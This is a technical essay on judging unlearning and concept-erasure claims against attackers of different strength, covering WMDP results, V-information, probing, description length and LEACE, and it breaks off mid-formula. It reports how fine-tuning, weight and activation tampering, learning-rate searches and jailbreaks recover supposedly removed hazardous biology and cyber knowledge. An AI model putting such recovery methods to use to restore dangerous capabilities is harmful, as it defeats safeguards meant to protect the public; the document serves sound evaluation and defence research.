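# Judging removal claims by attacker strength, from linear probes to weight access

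## What a removal claim says, and against whom

A removal claim states that a named class of attackers can no longer recover some target from a machine-learning model, so whether a removal succeeds depends on who tries to recover the target. The target may be an attribute such as a person's gender, a set of facts, or a capability such as helping someone plan a biological attack. Developers make such claims because European privacy law gives people a right to erasure, rights holders object to models that reproduce their text, and laboratories worry about models that could help with weapons. Retraining a large language model from scratch without the unwanted data usually costs too much, so researchers try to remove the target from the trained model instead.

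*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced WMDP-Bio, a widely used test of dangerous biological knowledge. Experts wrote its questions to be close to the most hazardous material without revealing it. Each question has four choices, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) Meta has published. It scored 70% on WMDP-Bio. They applied eight methods meant to remove the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, and one of them, Erasure of Language Memory, lowered the score to 24%. They then tested attacks on this modified model. The best of five attacks that change only the input text raised the score to 38%. The best of six attacks that change the model's weights or internal values raised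 it to 71%, the same score the original model reached under the same treatment.

So the statement "the hazardous biology is gone" is about right for this model if the attacker only asks questions, doubtful if the attacker searches hard for a good prompt, and false if the attacker can alter the model. A small alteration is enough, since 16 steps or fewer of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method in the study that left the model useful.

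Scores like these need a baseline from the same set-up. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 50.98% on 255 held-out WMDP-Bio questions before any unlearning, while Che and colleagues measured 70%. A tester who used the wrong baseline would misjudge how much an attack could still recover by about twenty points. Small question sets also add noise. Random guessing on 255 four-choice questions gives a score between about 20% and 30% in 95% of runs, so a model that knows none of the answers could score either 24% or 29%. A low score is also easier to interpret than a high one. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score may know the facts and still be unable to combine them.

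### Removing information and suppressing it

A language model processes an input through a stack of layers. Its representation of the input at each layer is a vector, or list of numbers. The values the model computes along the way are its activations. A probe is a classifier that a tester trains to predict the target from the representation. If a probe can predict from the vectors alone whether a biography describes a man or a woman, the vectors contain information about gender in a form the probe can use.

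Concept erasure changes representations so that an observer can no longer predict an attribute from them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or capabilities. Li and colleagues published one unlearning method with their WMDP benchmark. They first compute the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one that casts it as a novice in a hazardous subject and one that casts it as an expert. They then train the model on hazardous text so that its activations move in the novice direction, while a second term in the training objective keeps its activations on Wikipedia text where they were. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

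Such a result leaves open whether the knowledge has gone or the model has merely stopped expressing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact meaning, and they explain it with the founding date of the World Health Organization. The true date is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and the model had gone through the same training and the same unlearning in that other world. If the unlearning removes the fact, the final weights in the two worlds do not differ in any predictable way. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure. The condition is then

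I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. It also covers every attacker at once, however strong, and for that reason no tester can check it directly. What a tester can do is send particular attackers and see how far they get, and V-information, which measures what an observer limited to a stated family of predictors can learn, gives a way to say what their failure means.

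Suppression leaves the information in the weights and blocks its expression. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) provides an unusually clear example. It left every weight of Zephyr-7B unchanged and only redirected activations while the model ran. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the benchmark, fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Anyone able to switch off the redirection would recover the original model. A model can therefore score near chance on WMDP-Cyber and keep its general knowledge even though nothing has been removed.

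Because of this difficulty, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of their unlearned models. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence that their method does more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger do not accept this inference, because probes also fail on models that have been jailbroken. These models were unlearned with RMU, the method that later papers credit to Li and colleagues, yet people found inputs that make them produce what they were trained to withhold. A probe reads activations on particular inputs, so it can miss information stored in the weights.

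### What counts as success

Researchers who report a successful removal may mean any of three things. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor, given the representations, does better than the best constant guess. Equivalence to a retrained model means that nobody can tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the target data. Resistance to elicitation means that attackers of a stated kind try to recover the target and fail.

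Equivalence is hard to test on a large language model because retraining one for comparison is expensive. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this expense by using invented data about 200 fictitious authors, with biographies written by GPT-4 and 20 question-answer pairs each. A model is fine-tuned on all 200 authors and then unlearns 2, 10 or 20 of them. The tester compares it with a reference model fine-tuned only on the others.

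The comparison uses the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, the tester averages the probabilities the model gives to five wrong answers and divides by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right answer, with an adjustment for length. The tester uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's. The test's p-value is the "forget quality" score. A tiny p-value means that the unlearned model still behaves differently from one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above 0.05 on the smallest forget set, even with extra rounds of unlearning.

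*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses this measure. It applies the measure to all the forgotten authors together after a series of deletion requests, so an earlier deletion that has been undone counts against the method. But a high forget quality is weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the test found no difference in one statistic, which is computed from output probabilities and not from the weights. The model also learns about the invented authors late, in fine-tuning, whereas it learns most real targets during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that tests on facts learned late may overestimate how robust an unlearning method is.

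Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define equivalence by whether an adversary can tell an unlearned model from a control model retrained without the forgotten data. The adversary receives one of the two and has to say which it is. The adversary also has the original model, the full training data and the list of data to be forgotten. Unlearning succeeds if no efficient adversary beats chance by more than a negligible margin. In the black-box version, the adversary can only query the model, and in the white-box version, it can read the model's parameters. Every unlearning method they tested failed, though they ran these tests on image classifiers, not language models.

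A model can meet one criterion and miss another. A model retrained without the target data may still work out some answers from what it does know, so perfect equivalence to it does not guarantee that elicitation will fail. A badly damaged model resists elicitation easily but is nothing like a retrained one. Che and colleagues found something close to this when they tested a method called Tamper Attack Resistance. No attack in their suite got the resulting model above 36% on WMDP-Bio, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12. A removal claim therefore needs an accompanying figure for utility, meaning how well the model still does what it is meant to do.

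### Describing the attacker

An attacker class is defined by its access, methods, budget and prior knowledge of the target. If a removal claim doesn't specify all four, two honest testers can reach opposite conclusions about whether it holds.

Access is what the attacker can observe or change. An attacker who receives only vectors can do little beyond training probes on them. The user of a chat service sees text, and some services also return token probabilities. An attacker with access to activations can read or change the model's internal values while it runs. An attacker with the weights can do all of this and also train the model further.

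Attackers with equal access may use different methods, so one failed attack doesn't show that others would fail. Deeb and Roger point out that RMU models resisted many automated attacks well, but handwritten jailbreaks succeeded against them. Che and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

An attacker's budget can be measured in queries, examples, training steps, tokens or compute. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), an unlearned Zephyr-7B answered 26% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Three passes of relearning, which is further training to bring the target back, raised its score to 51%, and relearning with 60 examples raised it to 63%. With a hardened version of the same unlearning method, the model scored 26% after the three passes and 36% after relearning with the 60 examples. A removal claim that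 doesn't state a budget fails to distinguish these two models. The budget should also include the effort an attacker spends on tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a wide enough search over learning rates, which set the size of each training step, defeated every unlearning method tested.

An attacker's prior knowledge changes what a successful attack proves. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on certain answers and then gets those same answers out may have taught them to the model rather than recovered them. Deeb and Roger therefore give the attacker some of the removed facts and score only the recovery of others that can't be guessed from those given. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) provides similar evidence. Fine-tuning on texts from one hazardous domain, biology or cybersecurity, also brought back unlearned knowledge in the other, which is difficult to explain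 as teaching. An attacker may also know something about the defence, such as which unlearning procedure the developer used, and can choose an attack to suit it.

Attackers are usually ordered in six levels: linear probes, nonlinear probes, ordinary prompts, jailbreaks, access to activations, and fine-tuning with growing budgets. Whether these levels form a single scale is an empirical question, and Che and colleagues needed three components rather than one to account for 89% of the variation in attack success across their unlearned models. The order also mixes the complexity of an attacker's method with the access it requires. A linear probe uses the simplest method on the list, but it needs vectors that users of a chat service never see.

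### From the use of a model to its attacker

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, July 2026) sorts attackers by access, using three labels from computer security. A black-box attacker sends prompts and sees outputs. A gray-box attacker also knows something about the model's structure, or that a specific unlearning procedure has changed the model. A white-box attacker has the weights, gradients and activations.

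The term "gray-box" is used loosely. Shankar and colleagues count relearning among the gray-box attacks, but knowing a model's architecture isn't enough to train it. An attacker needs the weights or a provider that sells fine-tuning. In the table below, "gray-box" means that the attacker can fine-tune the model through a provider's service but can't see its internals.

| Use | What the attacker can touch | Attacks to test | Access label |
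|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors passed to a downstream classifier | Representations only | Linear probes; nonlinear probes as well, unless the classifier is sure to be linear | None fits, since there is no model to query |
| Text-only service | Inputs and outputs | Ordinary prompts, jailbreaks | Black-box |
| Service that offers fine-tuning | Inputs, outputs, and training on the attacker's own data | Prompts, jailbreaks, and fine-tuning up to the provider's limits | Gray-box |
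| Published or stolen weights | Everything | Prompts, jailbreaks, changes to activations, and fine-tuning up to what the attacker can afford | White-box |

When vectors go to a classifier, the "attacker" need not be hostile. A program that ranks job applicants will pick up gender from their encoded records if gender helps it fit past decisions, even if nobody intends this. The designer often knows exactly what kind of classifier will receive the vectors, so a narrow claim such as linear guardedness is more useful here than it would be for a chat model.

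How deep a removal has to go also depends on the harm. Shankar and colleagues distinguish behavioural suppression, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, which they define as matching a retrained model in both internals and outputs. If the worry is that a user will get a copyrighted passage word for word, they consider suppression sufficient under standard conditions. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, which none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves.

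According to the same survey, most published evaluations of unlearning assume black-box conditions, which understates the threat in most real deployments. Shankar and colleagues take this observation from an earlier paper and don't count the evaluations themselves. Li and colleagues are at least a partial exception, since they use linear probes. Still, the mismatch between testing and deployment does occur. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 for others to download and retrain, but Che and colleagues note that its published accounts of safety testing before those releases mention no attacks on weights or activations.

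## Stating the claim with usable information

To measure a removal claim, a tester needs a quantity that depends on the attacker. Mutual information, which Deeb and Roger use to define removal from a model's weights, measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn, whoever the attacker is. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an observer with neither the key nor enough computing power learns almost nothing.

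The same thing can happen with erased representations. Suppose a developer encrypts every vector with a public key and destroys the private one. The mutual information between the vectors and gender doesn't change, so by this measure the developer has removed nothing, although no realistic attacker can now recover gender from the vectors. More generally, any reversible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a code that assigns each distinct sentence its own integer. That integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the sentence's representation in BERT, an early language model, yet the BERT representation is far more useful.

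Mutual information is also hard to estimate from data. The long vectors in a sample are usually all different, so an unrestricted predictor could store the right answer for each one in a table. It would then score perfectly on the sample even if the vectors were unrelated to the target. A tester therefore has to restrict the predictors in some way to learn anything from a finite sample.

### V-information

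Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a predictive family V, the set of predictors the observer may use. Each predictor f takes an input x, or an empty input written ∅, and returns a probability for every possible value of the target Y. The probability it assigns to y given x is written f[x](y).

The family V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If any predictor in V outputs some distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every x and for ∅. This means the observer can always ignore the input. Most neural network families meet the condition, because a network whose input weights are all zero gives the same output for every input.

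A predictor pays a penalty of −log₂ f[x](y) for each case. The penalty is zero if it gave the right answer a probability of 1, one bit if it gave 50%, and 3.3 bits if it gave 10%. The V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can reach or approach, with the input and without it:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

V-information is the difference between the two:

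I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

V-information is the average number of bits the observer saves in predicting Y by seeing X. Under optional ignorance it is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of Y, up to the choice of units. The direction of the arrow in I_V(X→Y) matters because computing Y from X may be easy for an observer while computing X from Y is infeasible, as with encryption.

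Hewitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary probing experiment already estimates this quantity. Training searches V for the predictor with the lowest penalty, and the probe's average penalty on test data approximates H_V(Y|X). This average penalty is the probe's cross-entropy loss, so a tester who has been reporting accuracy only needs to report the loss.

For a removal claim about representations, let X be the representation after the removal. The target Y is removed against V if I_V(X→Y) = 0, or, with a tolerance ε, if I_V(X→Y) ≤ ε. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guardedness almost the same way, but with a strict inequality. Linear guardedness is the case in which V contains only linear predictors and the tolerance is zero.

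The tolerance ε applies to an average gain, so it can hide a large gain on one person. Suppose an attribute splits a population in half, so it holds one bit. A probe that guesses right 56% of the time, with the same modest confidence on everyone, gains about 0.01 bits. A probe that identifies one person in a hundred with certainty and learns nothing about the other ninety-nine also gains 0.01 bits, though the difference matters a good deal to the person identified. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version that measures the gain for each case, which is negative when seeing the input made the prediction worse. A tester who reports ε should also look at the largest pointwise gains.

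### Why a larger family covers a smaller one

Suppose a second family U contains every predictor in V. (This U is not the unlearning procedure called U earlier.) Suppose also that both families contain every constant predictor, meaning every predictor that outputs the same distribution for all inputs. Then removal against U implies removal against V. The proof has three steps.

1. With the input, U does at least as well as V, since every predictor in V is also available in U. So H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X).
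2. Without the input, the best possible prediction is the true frequency of each value of Y, and its average penalty is the Shannon entropy H(Y). Both families contain this constant predictor. So H_V(Y) = H_U(Y) = H(Y).
3. Subtracting gives I_V(X→Y) = H(Y) − H_V(Y|X) ≤ H(Y) − H_U(Y|X) = I_U(X→Y).

If I_U is zero, I_V is zero too, because I_V cannot be negative. More generally, for any tolerance ε, if I_U ≤ ε, then I_V ≤ ε.

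Xu and colleagues prove that H_V(Y) and H_V(Y|X) each fall or stay level as the family grows, a result called monotonicity. This result can't replace the second step, because the difference between the two entropies can still rise or fall.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Let Y be a fair coin and X a clue that matches it 60% of the time. Let V contain three predictors: one always gives heads a probability of 90%, one always gives tails 90%, and one gives 90% to whichever side the clue indicates. This family satisfies optional ignorance. Its best average penalty is 1.74 bits without the clue and 1.42 bits with it, so I_V is about 0.32 bits. Now let U be the same family plus a predictor that always gives 50-50. Its best average penalty is 1 bit with or without the clue, because the predictor that follows the clue is overconfident and does worse than 50-50. So I_U = 0. The smaller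 family seems to gain more from the clue only because it lacks the 50-50 prediction, which is the best one available without the clue.

In practice the condition is easy to meet. Xu and colleagues note that H_V(Y) equals H(Y) for a discrete target if the predictors end in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and the family satisfies optional ignorance. A probe with a softmax and a bias term, a learned constant added to each score, can approximate any constant distribution arbitrarily closely. Without the bias term, a linear probe whose output doesn't depend on its input can only give every class the same probability, so the argument fails for an attribute whose classes are not equally frequent.

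The ordering also requires that one family contain the other, not just that it be more powerful in a loose sense. Xu and colleagues trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from predictors that take a distance-weighted vote among the training examples. A small two-layer neural network still recovered the attribute from these features with an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither family contains the other, so hiding the attribute from the first did not guarantee hiding it from the second. The same pattern appeared on three datasets common in fairness research, with gender, age, or a combination of both as the attribute. Each type of attacker usually extracted least from features trained against that type.

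### A target that only the larger family can read

The converse is false. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, let X = (x₁, x₂), and let Y = x₁·x₂. Y is +1 when the entries are equal and −1 when they differ.

A log-linear predictor computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts it into a probability for Y = +1. Its penalty on a case is log₂(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = Y·s is positive if the score points the right way. The margins on the four equally likely inputs are:

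| x₁ | x₂ | Y | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −w₁ − w₂ + b |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −w₁ + w₂ − b |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | w₁ − w₂ − b |

The margins add up to zero whatever the weights. Since the penalty is a convex function of the margin, the average penalty is at least the penalty at a margin of zero, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Always predicting 50-50 also gives an average penalty of 1 bit. So X doesn't help the log-linear attacker predict Y, and I_V(X→Y) is exactly 0.

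If the attacker can also use the product x₁x₂ as a feature, it can compute the score s = a·x₁x₂. The margin is then a on all four inputs, and the penalty is log₂(1 + e^(−a)), which is below 0.01 bits at a = 5 and shrinks towards zero as a grows. Adding this one feature therefore raises the V-information from zero (perfect removal) to one bit (no removal), though an attacker with finite weights can only approach that value.

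### Computation can create usable information

Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality, which states that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function t. Computing something from X therefore cannot add information about Y. V-information can violate this inequality. In Xu and colleagues' encryption example, t decrypts a text and V is a class of language-processing programs, so I_V(t(X)→Y) is greater than I_V(X→Y), which is close to zero. In the product example, the function t(X) = x₁x₂ raises the log-linear attacker's information from zero to one bit.

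A claim about the vectors at one layer therefore doesn't necessarily extend to whatever a later program computes from them. If a downstream system applies t before a linear classifier, the tester has to check that the tested family includes linear predictors applied to t(X). Even a simple classifier can serve as t. Ravfogel and colleagues arrange data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the attribute alternating as in the product example. A four-class softmax classifier can identify the quadrant, and its output reveals the attribute, which a log-linear predictor could not recover from the original coordinates.

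Two attackers with the same computing power can also differ in what they see, which changes X rather than V. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The last layer of a language model multiplies the hidden state (its final representation) by a matrix W to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If W maps some direction v to a vector whose entries are all equal, then moving the hidden state along v doesn't change the output. An attacker who sees only the outputs therefore can't recover a target encoded only along v, even with unlimited computing power, while an attacker who reads the hidden state may recover all of it.

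Reisizadeh and colleagues also give bounds for directions that W nearly hides. These are less convincing because they require random variation in the hidden state that is independent of the context, but in the same set-up the context fully determines the hidden state. The exact case above doesn't need that assumption, and it is enough to show that a claim tested on outputs doesn't carry over to hidden states.

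*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) defines unlearning in terms of what the system still stores after a deletion request, since that is all an attacker could later obtain. An algorithm may fail the standard definition yet reveal nothing about the deleted data to an attacker who sees only the updated model and the samples still in storage. In the notation used here, a full removal claim has to name both X, what the attacker observes, and V, what the attacker can do with it.

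### What a measured zero means

A tester never sees the true I_V, only an estimate from N samples. Xu and colleagues define the empirical V-information Î_V by replacing both expectations with averages over the sample and choosing the best predictors for that same sample. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4·R_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

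R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities. It measures how closely these log-probabilities can follow random plus and minus signs attached to N samples, so it is large for a family flexible enough to fit noise. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

A measured zero therefore means that the usable information is no more than the margin on the right-hand side. If no predictor gives any outcome less than 1% probability, B is about 4.6 in natural logarithms. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is then about 0.36 bits, more than a third of the one bit in an evenly split binary attribute. Reducing that term to 0.01 bits would take about 13 million samples. This is a worst-case bound, and real errors are usually far smaller, but it shows that a zero from a few thousand samples doesn't prove the information is absent.

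The first term matters more as attackers get stronger. A richer family has a higher R_N, so a result of zero against it needs more data to be equally strong evidence. For linear predictors with bounded weights, Xu and colleagues derive a version whose margin depends on the vectors' norms rather than their number of entries, which helps when probing vectors with thousands of entries.

The bound may not apply directly to real probes, because it covers the best predictor for the sample, which gradient descent may not find, and most testers measure the penalty on held-out data instead. A flexible family can fit noise in the sample, so Î_V tends to come out too high. The held-out gain tends to come out too low, because a trained probe is just one member of V and its expected penalty on fresh data can't be lower than H_V(Y|X). A clear held-out gain therefore proves that a probe in V can still recover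 information about the target, but a gain of zero may only mean that training failed.

### The attacker's data and effort

V-information depends on the best predictor in the family and doesn't account for how hard that predictor is to find. Two representations can have the same V-information even if an attacker needs a hundred labelled examples to exploit one and a million to exploit the other. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and regard probing by description length as a complement.

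Voita and Titov (2020) introduced that method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a trained probe to compress the labels, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

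One way to do this is the online code. Alice sends Bob a small first block of labels without compression. They each train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, with each block roughly doubling the data, until Bob has all the labels. If the labels are easy to learn from the representations, the probe predicts well early and the total message is short. The alternative is a variational code, whose length directly includes the bits Alice needs to specify the probe's weights to the required precision.

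Voita and Titov tried both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with two sets of labels. One was the part of speech of each word. The other was a control task from earlier work, in which every word type gets a random tag, so that a probe can only memorise the tags. On ELMo's lowest layer a network with two hidden layers had these results:

| Labels | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
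|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.7% | 173 kilobits | 163 kilobits |
| Random tags | 96.3% | 302 kilobits | 267 kilobits |

By accuracy alone, the layer seems to encode random tags better than parts of speech. Codelength reverses this order because it also accounts for how hard the tags are to extract, and the random tags are much harder. After automatic pruning, the part-of-speech probe kept 33 and 49 units in its hidden layers, while the random-tag probe kept 214 and 137. Across the 10 probe settings that Voita and Titov tried on this layer, accuracy gave the wrong order in 8 and codelength gave the right order in all 10.

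Codelength helps distinguish erasure from obstruction when judging a removal claim. If a fully trained probe does as well after the removal as before it, but the online code has doubled in length, the method has made the target harder to recover but has not removed it. That may still help against an attacker with few examples. But the total codelength is too coarse to support a claim about such an attacker, because it adds up the probe's performance at every sample size. An attacker with 1,000 labelled examples corresponds to one point on the learning curve, and the tester should report that point. As Hewitt and colleagues observe, the tester also still has to choose which family of probes Alice and Bob will train.

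The definition can also include computing time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider all programs that can evaluate and sample from a probability distribution within a time limit T. They pick the program P* that minimizes the sum of its own length in bits and the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T, which measures the structure an observer can extract within the time limit. The average encoding length is the time-bounded entropy H_T, which measures what still looks random to that observer. A conditional version predicts Y from X.

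This measure describes encrypted data as it appears to an attacker with limited computation. A secure pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of k bits into n bits of output. The output's Shannon entropy is only k bits, because the seed determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a polynomial-time observer, the output's entropy is nearly n bits while its epiplexity stays close to a constant, which means the observer sees noise with nothing in it to learn.

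Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity for choosing training data, but it suggests a natural form for a removal claim against an attacker with limited time, which is that the shortest total code for Y is no shorter with X than without it. They show that the total S_T + H_T can't rise as the time limit grows, which resembles the monotonicity of V-entropy. As with V-entropy, the saving from X need not increase, because the code without X may also get shorter. This doesn't matter if Y is a series of fair coin flips, since more time doesn't make them more compressible.

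Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities with neural networks. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity, which is closely related to the online code, is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. When they search for the shortest code at each compute budget, they count about 6ND operations to train a network with N parameters on D tokens. These estimates reflect the compute an attacker really uses more closely, but they depend on the networks and training settings tried.

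### Attackers who prompt or retrain

So far the attacker has received fixed vectors and applied a predictor to them. Someone who searches for a jailbreak or fine-tunes a model follows a longer procedure, but the ordering argument carries over. Let A be a class of procedures, each of which takes the model M and tries to produce the target, and let the score be, for example, the share of questions answered correctly. Define the class's success as the best expected score any of its members can reach:

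S_A(M) = sup over a in A of E[score of a on M].

The target is removed against A, with tolerance ε, if S_A(M) is at most ε above a fixed baseline, such as the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. If a larger class A′ contains A, then S_A(M) ≤ S_A′(M), because every procedure in A is also in A′. Removal against A′ therefore implies removal against A. This directly generalises the argument for predictive families, though Xu and colleagues do not state it. V-information is the special case in which a procedure applies one predictor to X and the score is the negative of its penalty.

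The fixed baseline plays the same role here as the constant predictors did earlier. Suppose a tester instead compares the unlearned model with a filtered baseline, a model trained from the start without the target data, and gives both to the same attackers. Say prompting gets 30% from the unlearned model and 25% from the filtered one, a gap of five points. An attacker who may also fine-tune on the subject gets 60% from both, because fine-tuning teaches each model the answers, so the gap disappears for the larger class of attackers. Comparing with a filtered model can be very informative about where the answers came from, but a larger attacker class doesn't guarantee a gap at least as large.

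A test of an attacker with full access to the weights may not cover prompting attacks, so this also needs checking. Full access includes prompting in principle, since the attacker can always skip training and only write prompts, but a test that uses all of its fixed compute on training doesn't include a thorough search for prompts.

Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker gets one part of the removed facts and has to recover the held-out part, has the same structure with one more layer. The developer looks for

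min over unlearning methods, max over attacks, of E[accuracy on the held-out facts].

The inner maximum is S_A(M) for the class of all attacks that may use the given facts. The outer minimum applies to a developer choosing a method, and someone judging a finished model doesn't need it. Deeb and Roger also require that, in a model that never knew either set of facts, training on the given facts does not improve accuracy on the held-out ones. This keeps the baseline fixed, because the attacker cannot raise the score by teaching the model the held-out facts.

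Deeb and Roger's maximum is over every attack, but they study only one, retraining on the given facts, so the accuracy they measure is a lower bound on that maximum. They take high accuracy on the held-out facts to mean that the mutual information between the weights and the answers must be high, but accuracy near chance to mean only that it is "probably low".

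## Testing with linear probes

A tester can simulate an attacker limited to linear probes in about a minute, and a theorem states exactly when that attacker fails.

### Running the test

The tester needs a set of representations, each labeled with the target, such as the gender of the person in a biography. Labels for the downstream task, such as the person's profession, also help because some leaks show up only among people with the same profession. The test has four steps.

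1. Split the data into three parts, with everything from one person in the same part. Otherwise a probe may score well by recognising individuals.
2. Fit the eraser on one part.
3. Apply the eraser to all the vectors and train a fresh linear probe, usually a logistic regression, on another part. An old probe won't do, because it can fail merely because the vectors have moved.
4. Score the probe on the remaining part and compare it with the best constant guess.

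*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows this scheme with five test folds. It fits the eraser on 80% of the people outside the test fold and trains attackers on the other 20%, holding back a tenth of each group to choose between models.

The probe's reduction in log loss relative to this constant guess, measured on held-out data, estimates the V-information available to a linear observer. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) scores concepts by the same kind of reduction and optionally divides it by the constant guess's loss, so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

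The tester should report accuracy as well. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe can favour the right answer every time, but only by a tiny margin. If it always gives the right answer a probability of 51%, its accuracy is perfect, yet it gains only 0.03 bits. Strong regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small, can produce such a result.

A probe will also sometimes beat chance by luck. To measure this, He and colleagues shuffled the attribute labels in the attacker's training data and repeated the attack. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random case with the attribute scores higher than a random case without it. Their noise margin above the chance level of 0.5 was 0.023 on a large set of face photographs and 0.079 on a smaller set of chest X-rays.

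### The theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following conditions are equivalent, provided that every class has a positive probability and the vectors have a finite mean:

- No linear predictor Mx + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. This is linear guardedness.
- Every class has the same mean vector.
- Every entry of the vector has zero covariance with every class indicator, which is 1 for cases in the class and 0 for all others.

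A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Log loss and squared error are convex.

Equal class means imply guardedness because no linear predictor Mx + b can then beat a constant guess. Since the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean μ, the predictor therefore does no better than always guessing Mμ + b.

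To prove the converse, we can use the log loss and start from the best constant guess, which assigns each class j a probability equal to its frequency p_j. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights for class j is proportional to p_j(μ − μ_j), where μ_j is the mean of class j. If μ_j differs from μ, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant guess. Guardedness therefore requires all classes to have the same mean.

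The covariance condition follows because the covariance between entry i of the vector and the indicator of class j is the class's probability, p_j, times the difference between the entry's mean in class j and its overall mean. Since p_j is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

The theorem lets a tester check guardedness on a sample by comparing class means, without training anything. It also means that a representation guarded under the log loss is guarded under every other convex loss.

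But accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose each vector has a single entry and two classes are equally common. In class A the entry is +1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%, while in class B it is −1 in 90% and +9 in 10%. Both means are zero, so the data are linearly guarded and a fitted logistic regression outputs a constant. A rule that predicts A when the entry is positive and B when it is negative is still right 90% of the time. He et al. make the same point about AUC. Linear guardedness covers only linear predictors judged by a convex loss, so an attacker who searches directly for a good threshold may do better.

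### The eraser, with numbers

An eraser of the form r(x) = Px + b produces linear guardedness exactly when P maps every column of Σ_XY to zero, where Σ_XY is the matrix of covariances between vector entries and class indicators. Many choices of P do this. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − μ)

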